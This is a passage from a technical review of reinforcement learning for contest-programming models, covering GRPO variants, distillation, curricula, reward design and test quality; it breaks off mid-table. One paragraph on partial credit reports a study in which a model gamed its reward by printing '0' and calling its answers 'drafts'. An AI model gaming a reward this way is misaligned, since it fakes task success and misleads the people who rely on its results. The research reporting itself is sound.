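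This is hard to describe as making an already common solution more frequent. However, the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never got past zero, even with partial credit. In another experiment, models trained to simulate bouncing balls could combine skills they had learned separately, passing 60–70% of such tasks, but they failed almost completely when a task needed a different kind of solution.

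Newer work makes the original evidence look weaker but does not overturn it. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that neighbouring values of pass@k come from the same samples, so two curves can cross by chance. Only one of nine public models trained by reinforcement learning showed a statistically supported crossing, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for testing several models.

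The limit on response length can also distort the comparison. On 542 short Python problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, two trained models beat the original model at one attempt and did not do reliably worse at up to 64. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, they did worse than the original at every number of attempts because they hit the limit more often.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new mathematics problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss, but the two 1.5-billion-parameter models did, including ProRL, despite its long training. ProRL led the model it was trained from by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128 attempts.

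The decline came from a small minority of problems. ProRL's base model solved two particular problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On problems like the second, the trained models kept repeating the same wrong answer. In a controlled experiment, four versions of another small model were trained with GRPO and one with SFT. The GRPO versions fell behind the original model at about 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096, while the SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

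*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that generalises the example of the two approaches. Suppose a model has a fixed set of strategies, and each is the only one that can solve certain problems. Since the probabilities of the strategies add up to one, making one more likely makes another less likely, so any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Liu also shows that this trade-off can disappear if one strategy works on almost all problems. But the theorem assumes that the model has every strategy before training, so it does not rule out that training creates new ones.

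Reinforcement learning compares less favourably with SFT on code than on mathematics. *LUMOS* (2026) compared two versions of a 13-billion-parameter model on HumanEval. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored about the same as the SFT version with one attempt per problem (45.3% against 44.8%), but lower with eight (54.4% against 59.0%). On a second benchmark of short programs, it scored slightly higher than the SFT version with both one and eight attempts.

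Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from models more often producing solutions they could already reach, but the experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that models are not always limited to those solutions. All these tests used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the same is true of o3. In a contest that allows ten or 50 submissions, a large gain in success on the first attempt is likely to outweigh a small loss in success over several hundred attempts. The loss could matter more to a system like GenCluster, which generates thousands of programs and needs only one to be right.

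### Training a model to doubt its own program

Refinement can raise scores without special training. Ficek and colleagues report that the 550-billion-parameter model that scored 502 points on the 2025 IOI problems with GenCorrect had no code-specific reinforcement learning. But GenCorrect relies on verdicts from the judge. A model that has only the public tests may stop revising as soon as its program passes them, even if the program would fail the hidden ones.

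*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model up to 16 attempts at a problem. If a program fails a public test, the model receives the program, the test and the wrong output, and tries again. Even if the program passes every public test, the model must re-examine it for mistakes, inefficiency and answers copied from the examples. The model starts over after four failures in a row and submits the latest version after eight passes in a row.

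They then trained the model to revise. From its own attempts at 4,500 contest problems, they built about 4,200 exercises that asked it to repair a failed program or recheck one without being told whether it was correct. They used GRPO with a reward that gives partial credit:

R = (k / n)²

where n is the number of tests and k is the number passed before the first failure. With 20 tests, a program that first fails on the 11th earns (10/20)² = 0.25, and one that first fails on the 19th earns (18/20)² = 0.81. A pass-or-fail reward would give both zero. Squaring makes the later tests worth more, which discourages the model from settling for the early ones.

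The following results are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 175 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Further training | Single attempt | With the refinement procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Revision exercises, pass-or-fail reward | 55.4% | 61.4% |
| Original problems only, squared reward | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Revision exercises, unsquared partial credit | 59.9% | 65.1% |
| Revision exercises, squared reward | 61.6% | 67.8% |

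Even without training, the procedure added about seven percentage points. The full method added almost six more, which brought the small model within five points of a single attempt by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The exercises helped, but the choice of reward mattered more, since the same exercises produced almost no improvement with pass-or-fail rewards.

Continued doubt also did better than sampling until a program passed the public tests, which gave the trained model 64.7%. The model abandoned a correct answer on only 2.3% of problems. After training, it revised slightly less often, averaging 8.7 rounds instead of 9.3, while its average response grew from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning within each attempt rather than better revision.

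## Open-weight models trained for contest programming

OpenAI published scores for o1 and o3 but little about how it trained them, so other groups had to work out the method themselves. Several then released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, along with their training recipes. Researchers can use these recipes to study how much of a model's contest skill comes from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating a model that already has the skill.

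### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described two models that DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. To make R1-Zero, they applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model, without SFT, using problems in mathematics, science, logic and programming. About 17,000 of the problems came from programming contests.

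The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the required tags. A solution to a contest problem counted as correct if it passed the tests. Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model because they had seen models learn to exploit such rewards in large training runs, and because retraining one would take additional resources. The contest websites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their original tests, so DeepSeek used an older model to write new tests for thousands of their problems and checked them against correct and incorrect submissions.

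R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over the full run. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and scores and answer lengths both jumped. The model reached a Codeforces rating of 1444, between the ratings OpenAI reported for o1-preview and o1, although ratings from different sets of contests are only roughly comparable.

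R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 1444 | 50.0% |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand examples | 1534 | 57.5% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 1687 | 63.5% |
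| R1 after SFT on about 800,000 examples | 1746 | 64.6% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 2029 | 65.9% |

Guo and colleagues call the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal. The LiveCodeBench score fits that description, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in that stage, more than in any other.

Models trained with reinforcement learning also generated most of the SFT data. R1-Zero generated the reasoning for the initial examples, which people and another model then edited for readability. Later, the partly trained R1 generated about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers.

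The training data also included 8,000 bug fixes based on GitHub issues. But Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long, and they saw no large improvement over DeepSeek's previous model on those tasks.

### Changes to GRPO

Groups that tried to repeat DeepSeek's results with plain GRPO got lower scores. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and reached 30% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached from the same starting model. After changing several details of the algorithm, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They tested only mathematics, but developers of coding models soon adopted their changes.

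GRPO as first described here left out two safeguards that limit how far training moves the model. With them, the quantity to maximise for each token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here A is the advantage of the rollout, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token in a successful rollout has become 1 + ε times as likely, the update stops raising its probability. The last term penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets the penalty's strength.

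The KL penalty comes from training chatbots on human preferences, where developers want the model to stay close to the original model. A model that learns to reason at length has to move far from the original, so DAPO removed the penalty. DeepSeek had kept the penalty but weakened it by setting its coefficient β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with a new copy every 400 steps.

DAPO also raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 1% probability stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The old limit therefore mainly held back unlikely tokens. In early runs, the rollouts for some problems became almost identical, which leaves GRPO with little to compare.

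Plain GRPO averages the loss within each rollout before averaging across rollouts, so a token in a 20,000-token rollout counts a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token rollout. Long, rambling failures are therefore penalized only lightly per token. DAPO weights all tokens equally instead. Penalizing rollouts that hit the length limit may also punish reasoning that was sound but unfinished. DAPO first left these rollouts out of the update, then introduced a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

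When a problem's rollouts all passed or all failed, the system discarded them and sampled other problems until it had a full batch. DAPO calls this dynamic sampling.

The team added the changes one at a time, each on top of the previous ones. Leaving out truncated rollouts raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%, the higher clipping limit raised it to 38%, the gradual length penalty to 41%, equal token weights to 42%, and dynamic sampling to 50%. The size of each gain may depend on this order. Removing the KL penalty was not a separate step, so these results don't show how much that helped.

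### Starting from a model that already reasons

Few groups can afford millions of rollouts from a model as large as DeepSeek's. A cheaper way to start is distillation, or SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model. DeepSeek released several small models distilled from R1. Agentica, a research group in Berkeley, took one with 14 billion parameters and trained it on about 24,000 contest problems to produce *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* (2025). Luo, Tan and colleagues, who led the work, report that training took two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 13,000 chip-hours.

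They removed the KL penalty, raised the clipping limit and left truncated rollouts out of the update, as in DAPO. They filtered problems by difficulty before training instead of using dynamic sampling, which they found too slow. They also dropped the commonly used entropy bonus, which keeps the model's choices varied, because it had made training collapse.

Agentica raised the limit on rollout length from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 after 180 steps. Starting with shorter rollouts reduced the compute needed for much of the model's early learning. The effect on LiveCodeBench depended heavily on how many tokens the models could generate when tested.

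| Token limit in the test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50.2% | 45.6% |
| 32,000 | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| 64,000 | 53.0% | 60.6% |

At the shortest output limit, DeepCoder scored lower than the model it was trained from, because its longer answers were often cut off. At longer limits it scored up to 7.6 points higher, while the original model did not improve when the limit was doubled for the last time. Training therefore taught DeepCoder, at least in part, to make use of longer reasoning. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1791 to 1936.

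Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, released in January 2026, trained a newer 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems and raised its LiveCodeBench score from 60.8% to 67.9%. Only 2.6 points of that gain appeared at the 40,960-token limit used in training, and the rest came from doubling the limit for the test. The Qwen model has the same score at both limits before this training, which suggests that Nous Research may have measured it only once.

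Nous Research also tested the KL penalty on 64 problems that the original model solved only some of the time. The training reward barely moved until they set the penalty to zero. This was a small check on training problems, and DeepSeek succeeded with a weak penalty and a changing reference copy of the model, so removing the penalty isn't essential.

Other details of the algorithm mattered less. DAPO and two alternatives that treat each rollout as a unit finished within 0.3 points of one another at the shorter limit. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found larger differences with smaller models, where another variant of GRPO consistently beat both the original and DAPO. The tests used to compute the reward can also matter. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), reinforcement learning on problems and tests from an existing collection raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's LiveCodeBench score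 from 54.1% to 57.3%, while training on the paper's own problems and tests raised it to 59.1%.

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran et al., 2025) used no reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned Qwen models on 736,712 solutions, with reasoning, that R1 wrote for 28,904 contest problems. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.4% on LiveCodeBench problems from the same months as DeepCoder's test, with a limit of about 31,000 tokens. DeepCoder scored 57.9% with a similar limit, so fine-tuning on more of R1's solutions did at least as well as fine-tuning on fewer and then applying reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.8%, compared with 65.6% for R1 itself.

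Performance was still improving when Ahmad and colleagues ran out of data, and adding varied, difficult problems helped most. Whether R1's solutions were correct mattered surprisingly little. A model fine-tuned on 151,251 solutions that passed their tests scored 47.0%, while one fine-tuned on the same number of failing solutions scored 52.3%. Training on all 445,618 solutions gave 54.1%.

The experiment suggests that a strong model's reasoning about a hard problem can be worth imitating even if the final program is wrong. It doesn't show that errors themselves are good for a model, because the failed solutions came from harder problems. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward cannot use failed attempts as examples to imitate.

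### Nemotron-Cascade 2: one domain after another

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* presents an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion for each token. The model scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI problems with 2,000 generated programs, just above the gold threshold. With up to 5,000 programs, its score could rise to 507.66.

The SFT data for contest programming consisted of 4.2 million solutions that gpt-oss-120b generated for about 165,000 problems. Unlike Ahmad and colleagues, the Nvidia team kept only correct solutions wherever it had tests. SFT also covered many other subjects.

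The team then applied reinforcement learning to one domain, or a small group of similar domains, at a time. The order was instruction following; a mix of science questions, tool use and structured output; human preferences; long documents; contest programming; and repository-level software engineering. Training on domains in sequence lets developers choose settings that suit each one. It also saves time, because a batch that mixes short answers with long programs takes as long as its slowest rollouts and tests.

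A later training stage can undo an earlier one, so the team ordered the stages to limit this damage. For instance, they trained the model to follow instructions before training it on human preferences. Instruction training made the model's answers less appealing to people, but preference training hardly affected how well it followed instructions.

To recover abilities that had slipped anyway, the team inserted a stage of on-policy distillation before the training on human preferences. The model writes its own answer, and an earlier version that was better in that domain serves as its teacher. The advantage of each token y is

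a = log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student 40%, the advantage is about −1.39. Unlike in GRPO, each token receives its own advantage. On a mathematics test, this method raised the score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps.

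For the contest stage, the team used only 3,500 hard problems, with 16 rollouts each and up to 118,000 tokens per rollout. The reward was again pass or fail. Checking the 2,048 programs from one step took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores.

The finished model performed much like gpt-oss-120b, which is about four times as large and had generated its coding examples. The finished model scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench and gpt-oss-120b scored 87.0%, and both had an estimated Codeforces rating of 2320. On medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder collection, the finished model scored 27.6%, compared with 31.1% for gpt-oss-120b. These results reflect all the stages combined, so they don't show how much the contest stage contributed.

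### Separating imitation from reinforcement learning

Ficek and colleagues measured the two contributions separately in September 2026. Their small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, started from another Nvidia model with the same architecture as Nemotron-Cascade 2. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on 1.2 million solutions generated by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran 39 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. The scores below are for a single attempt.

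| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, share of points | 21.7% | 46.7% | 48.5% |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 16.9% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 71.6% |

SFT accounts for 89% to 98% of the total gain, depending on the benchmark. Ficek and colleagues also tried 30 steps of reinforcement learning from different starting points. The IOI score reached 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7% when starting after one, two and three passes through the SFT data, compared with 24.9% without SFT.

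The paper gives several reasons for the small gains from reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model was already strong, and the reward was sparse. GRPO also needs both passing and failing attempts at a problem, so it helps mainly on problems at the limit of the model's ability. SFT had the advantage of strong teachers, whose solutions could show the student approaches that it rarely or never found itself.

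These explanations are plausible, but the experiment used little reinforcement learning. Its 30 steps covered 1,920 problems, fewer than the 2,847 in the training set, and produced about 31,000 rollouts. R1-Zero's training produced more than 170 times as many rollouts, although with a lower length limit. Agentica trained DeepCoder for more than 180 steps and raised its LiveCodeBench score by over seven points, even though the starting model had already been distilled from R1.

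The starting model also makes the run without SFT hard to interpret. Ficek and colleagues call this model the base model, but Nvidia had already trained it with SFT and reinforcement learning. The rise from 21.7% to 24.9% therefore measures the effect of additional reinforcement learning, and is little evidence of how well the method would work on a newly pretrained model.

### Where the teachers got their skill

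DeepSeek-V4-Flash was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT on its solutions passed on some of the results of that training. The ablation compares two ways of improving a small model when a better one is available to copy. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning contributed only a few percent of the final model's skill.

How much SFT helps also depends on the teacher. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned their 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, on solutions from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% on the 2025 IOI problems, and its solutions raised the student's score from 45.5% to 50.7%. GLM-5.2, another model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 66.0%, and its solutions raised the student's score from 45.5% to 59.4%. They did not try reinforcement learning on Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC because it would have cost too much.

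A student model can outscore its teacher on some benchmarks. After SFT alone, the small model scored 70.7% on LiveCodeBench Pro, slightly above the 69.5% of its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it scored well below the teacher on the IOI and ICPC problems.

DeepSeek-R1's developers, by contrast, relied mainly on their own models for reasoning examples. The two stages of reinforcement learning added 153 and 283 points to R1's Codeforces rating, while the large SFT stage between them added 59. R1-Zero had learned to solve contest problems without SFT, but Guo and colleagues found many answers by OpenAI models among the web pages used for pretraining and acknowledge that the base model may have learned from them.

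## Choosing training problems and checking their tests

A contest problem is useful for reinforcement learning only if the model sometimes solves it and its tests distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Few problems meet both conditions. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 contest problems for their Nvidia models and used only 3,219 of them for reinforcement learning.

### How difficulty affects the training signal

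GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program passes or every program fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the n rollouts are independent, the chance of a mixed group is

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here pⁿ is the chance that all the programs pass, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail.

| Success rate p | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
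| 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

A problem the model solves 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 5% of the time. At a success rate of 0.5%, a trainer would need about 830 groups of 16, or over 13,000 programs, to get 64 mixed groups. At 50%, 64 groups would almost always be enough.

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. Four groups of 16 use as many rollouts as one group of 64, and at p = 0.5% they produce slightly more mixed groups on average (0.31 compared with 0.27). But a single success gets an advantage of about 7.9 in a group of 64 and 3.9 in a group of 16, so the larger group gives more weight to a rare correct program.

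### Filtering by pass rate

The simplest filter is to measure the model's pass rate on each problem before training and drop the easiest ones. *MiMo* (2025), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, describes a filter in which the fine-tuned model attempted each coding problem 16 times and the team removed those it solved every time. About 30,000 problems remained after this and other checks.

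*Nemotron-Cascade 2* measured difficulty with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and dropped every problem that model solved in all eight attempts. That left the 3,500 hard problems used in its contest stage. Eight attempts are a rough measure, since a problem that gpt-oss-120b solves 90% of the time still has a 57% chance of staying in the set.

A filter applied before training also goes out of date as the model improves. *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which corrects for this by discarding uniform groups at every step, but generating the discarded rollouts takes time. In a five-step measurement by the MiMo team, training without dynamic sampling ran 2.45 times as fast as training with a simple version of it. Training with a better-scheduled version ran 2.29 times as fast as with the simple one.

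The team also tried permanently removing problems once the model solved them every time, but this made training unstable. They instead moved these problems to a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time.

### Curricula of harder problems

A curriculum changes the mix of problems during training, usually from easier to harder. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested one at Tencent on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After SFT, the first stage used about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty, with eight rollouts each. The second started with the 72 hardest of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, then narrowed to the hardest 50 and finally 25, with at least 64 rollouts per problem.

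The scores below are for a single attempt. None of these test problems were used in the reinforcement learning.

| Training | LiveCodeBench (166 problems) | LeetCode contests (32) | Codeforces contests (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.2% | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| All 9,000 mixed problems | 67.6% | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| All 175 LiveCodeBench problems | 50.6% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Hard stage only | 63.6% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
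| Both stages | 69.9% | 65.3% | 18.2% |
| Both stages, 109 more hard problems | 71.2% | 67.8% | 18.8% |

The two stages together did better than either alone, and adding hard problems helped a little more. However, the hard stage also used at least eight times as many rollouts per problem, so the extra gain could come from the harder problems, the larger groups, or both. The Codeforces gain over SFT is about two more problems out of 33.

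Training on all 175 LiveCodeBench problems roughly halved the LeetCode score. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the easy problems in that set. The set's small size probably doesn't fully explain it, because the hard stage used even fewer problems without such a large drop. But the failed run also used the first stage's settings, which may have contributed.

They then trained on four problems to see how learning differed between them. Within 60 steps, the model's success rate on two of them rose from 15.6% and 22% to about 80%. On a third it rose from 12% to 36.7%, and on the fourth it stayed at 12.5%. GRPO needs mixed groups to learn from a problem, but they don't guarantee learning. With eight rollouts, a 12.5% success rate produces a mixed group about two times in three, so the fourth problem gave plenty of signal, yet the model did not improve on it.

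The skills that easier problems teach matter as well as their difficulty. Sun and colleagues, who trained a model on the robot-sorting puzzles, tried two curricula for the same target task, which was to accept only tapes that contain a given colour pattern. Both curricula began with basic puzzles and then moved to intermediate sets of about equal difficulty. The model mastered the target after practising on puzzles about matching more general patterns, but made little progress on it after practising on puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers.

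Evidence from outside programming also supports training on hard problems. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) used GRPO on subsets of reasoning problems and found that the hardest subset gave the largest gains, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. But one of its main datasets, GSM8K, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the models could probably solve even the hardest of these some of the time. The finding therefore supports training on problems near the limit of a model's ability more than on those far beyond it.

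A filter can remove the problems from which a model would learn most. The model trained by Sun and colleagues could not solve any of the pattern puzzles at first but later mastered them, so a rule requiring at least one success would have discarded them all. Sun and colleagues point out that training on a large mixed collection returns to each hard problem too rarely for such breakthroughs to be common, and that average scores hide the few that occur.

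### Partial credit

Partial credit makes a group of programs useful for training even if none of them passes every test. The MiMo team based its version on the IOI's subtasks. They had several models attempt each problem, then sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the programs passed them. Under their strict rule, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones. Under the soft rule, a level's points are split equally among its tests, and a program earns the share for each test it passes.

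Suppose the easy, medium and hard levels are worth 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A program passes all the easy tests, eight of the ten medium ones and one of the five hard ones. The strict rule gives it 0.2, and the soft rule gives it 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.54.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared several rewards while keeping everything else fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 768 steps on 3,521 problems and tested it on 403 others.

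| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Fraction passed, harder tests weighted more | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Fraction passed for 256 steps, then pass or fail | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit made the model improve faster at first, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final single-attempt score was 46.4% with the pass-or-fail reward and 44.2% with partial credit.

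One study examined 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test. It calculated how one update based on partial credit would change the probability of a known correct program, and the probability barely changed. The reason seems to be that a program that passes more tests isn't always closer to a correct solution.

Partial credit for passing some of the tests can favour a program with a dead-end method over one that is closer to correct. One problem asks for a grid in which each number is replaced by the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each one passed 84% of the tests before the integers grew so large that it became too slow. Another program's approach was closer to the correct one, but it passed fewer tests because of a mistake. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the failures and found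 that on 57.4% of the problems, training would reinforce at least one program with a dead-end method while penalizing one that needed only a small repair.

This is consistent with the success of partial credit on the robot-sorting puzzles, where the model had no full passes to learn from at first. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once by the end, and could learn from those. So partial credit seems most useful when there are almost no full passes in the whole training set. The exact rule for giving partial credit may matter too, since the squared reward in *RefineRL* counts only the tests passed before the first failure.

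Partial credit also allows reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writing programs in Lua earned a reward of 0.2 when its program ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to collect this reward with programs that ignored the problem, such as ones that only printed "0", and it often called the answer a "draft" beforehand. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a strictly pass-or-fail reward to avoid such behaviour.

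Partial credit can limit the damage from faulty tests. *X-Coder* (2026) used synthetic tests, of which 5.27% had the wrong expected output. If such errors were independent, about two thirds of 20-test suites would contain at least one, and a pass-or-fail reward would reject every correct program for those problems. With a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, one bad test in 20 lowers a correct program's score only to 0.95. The other rollouts are scored on the same test, so much of the loss cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The loss does not cancel if a wrong program makes the same mistake as the test and passes it.

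### Measuring faulty tests

Bad tests also make difficulty hard to measure. If every attempt fails, the problem may be too hard or its tests may reject correct programs, and if every attempt passes, the problem may be easy or its tests may accept incorrect programs. Since most contest sites keep their tests private, people who build training sets usually have to write their own.

For CodeContests, the dataset used to fine-tune AlphaCode, DeepMind created extra tests by mutating existing inputs, or making small changes to them. This takes little effort, but the new inputs can break the rules in the problem statement. For example, a problem may give a list of tasks, some of which must come before others, and ask for a valid order. A random change may make two tasks depend on each other, so no valid order exists and even a correct program may crash or print a meaningless answer.

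*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% followed their problem's input rules. It then ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts against the tests. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, so a model that solved one of these problems would usually get no reward. One cause was invalid inputs, and another was that CodeContests compared outputs with a single stored answer even when a problem had many valid ones.

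Tests can also be too lenient, especially towards slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the tests in CodeContests are too slow to pass the official tests.

Random tests can let a slow program pass because they rarely include the inputs that make it slow. Suppose a task gives a tree, which is a network that branches out from a root, and asks for the sum of the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks the whole path for each node. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short, and the program takes on the order of a million steps. If the tree is a single chain, the program takes about five billion steps, but random tests would almost never include a chain.

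Language models have also tended to miss such cases when writing tests. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests by GPT-4.1 exposed 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that exceeded the time limit. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably out of date, but many training sets rely on tests written by models of that generation.

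### Building better tests

Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ by having language models write short programs that generate test inputs, because a model cannot easily write out a large input, such as a graph with a million nodes. One model reads the problem, identifies mistakes contestants might make, and writes a generator program with about 20 commands for producing small, large and unusual inputs. A second model writes a validator, which checks every input against the rules in the problem statement. When an input fails, the validator reports the reason and the first model revises its generator.

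The validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues run it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which it should accept, and return any errors to the model that wrote the validator. This catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that is missing a rule.

For problems with several valid answers, another model writes a checker. In the task-ordering problem, the checker tests whether the program's output puts each task after the ones it depends on. Storing every valid order would be impractical because n tasks can have up to n! of them. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their own collection needed a special rule for comparing answers.

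The largest version of CodeContests+ averages 98 tests per problem, about as many as CodeContests, but it has almost twice as many problems whose tests meet a given standard for both accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones. Even the smallest version, with 25 tests per problem, has over 80% more such problems than CodeContests.

HardTests, a dataset by He and colleagues, goes further in looking for worst cases. They asked GPT-4o to describe several flawed solutions to each problem, such as one that tries every possibility, and then to write programs that generate inputs meant to make those solutions fail. For yes-or-no problems, other programs generate inputs for each answer, because random inputs might nearly all give the same answer. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The model calls cost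 an average of $0.23 per problem.

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Both were measured on problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. TACO is an older collection whose test inputs came directly from a language model.

| Programs written by | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HardTests: precision / recall |
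|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Humans | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

HardTests did best on programs by both models, but TACO had slightly higher precision on human submissions. The HardTests paper attributes the difference to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the models' failures but only 14.9% of the human ones. Precision also falls when correct programs are rare. On the hardest problems, precision on the Qwen model's programs was 10.8% with the CodeContests tests and 55.9% with HardTests, so even with HardTests about 44% of the rewards on those problems would go to wrong programs.

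*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found about 6,000 submissions in CodeContests+ on which the existing tests disagreed with the official verdict. Its system imitates a Codeforces practice called hacking, in which contestants look for inputs that break one another's programs. An AI agent reads a submission, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected bug, and writes a generator for an input that makes the submission fail. A trusted solution supplies the correct output.

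Before attacking submissions, the agent tries to make the judging tools fail. It looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts or legal inputs that it rejects, and for wrong answers that the checker accepts or right answers that it rejects. A human had to repair these tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where answers are difficult to check. Experts reviewed 600 of the resulting tests and found them all valid.

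Adding tests can also make correct solutions fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught a wrong program but were so demanding that most correct solutions ran out of time. Its procedure removes the worst tests first and drops the problem only if correct solutions still fail too often. Dropping such problems immediately would bias the problem set against hard ones, which most need stronger tests.

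### Effects of better tests on training

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on the same problems, once with the old tests and once with those from CodeContests+. On LiveCodeBench, the CodeContests+ tests raised scores from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are modest considering how many correct programs the old tests rejected. One possible reason is that a problem whose tests reject nearly everything produces few groups with both passing and failing programs, so it wastes compute more than it misleads the model.

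He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 5,000 problems. They tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Tests used in training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
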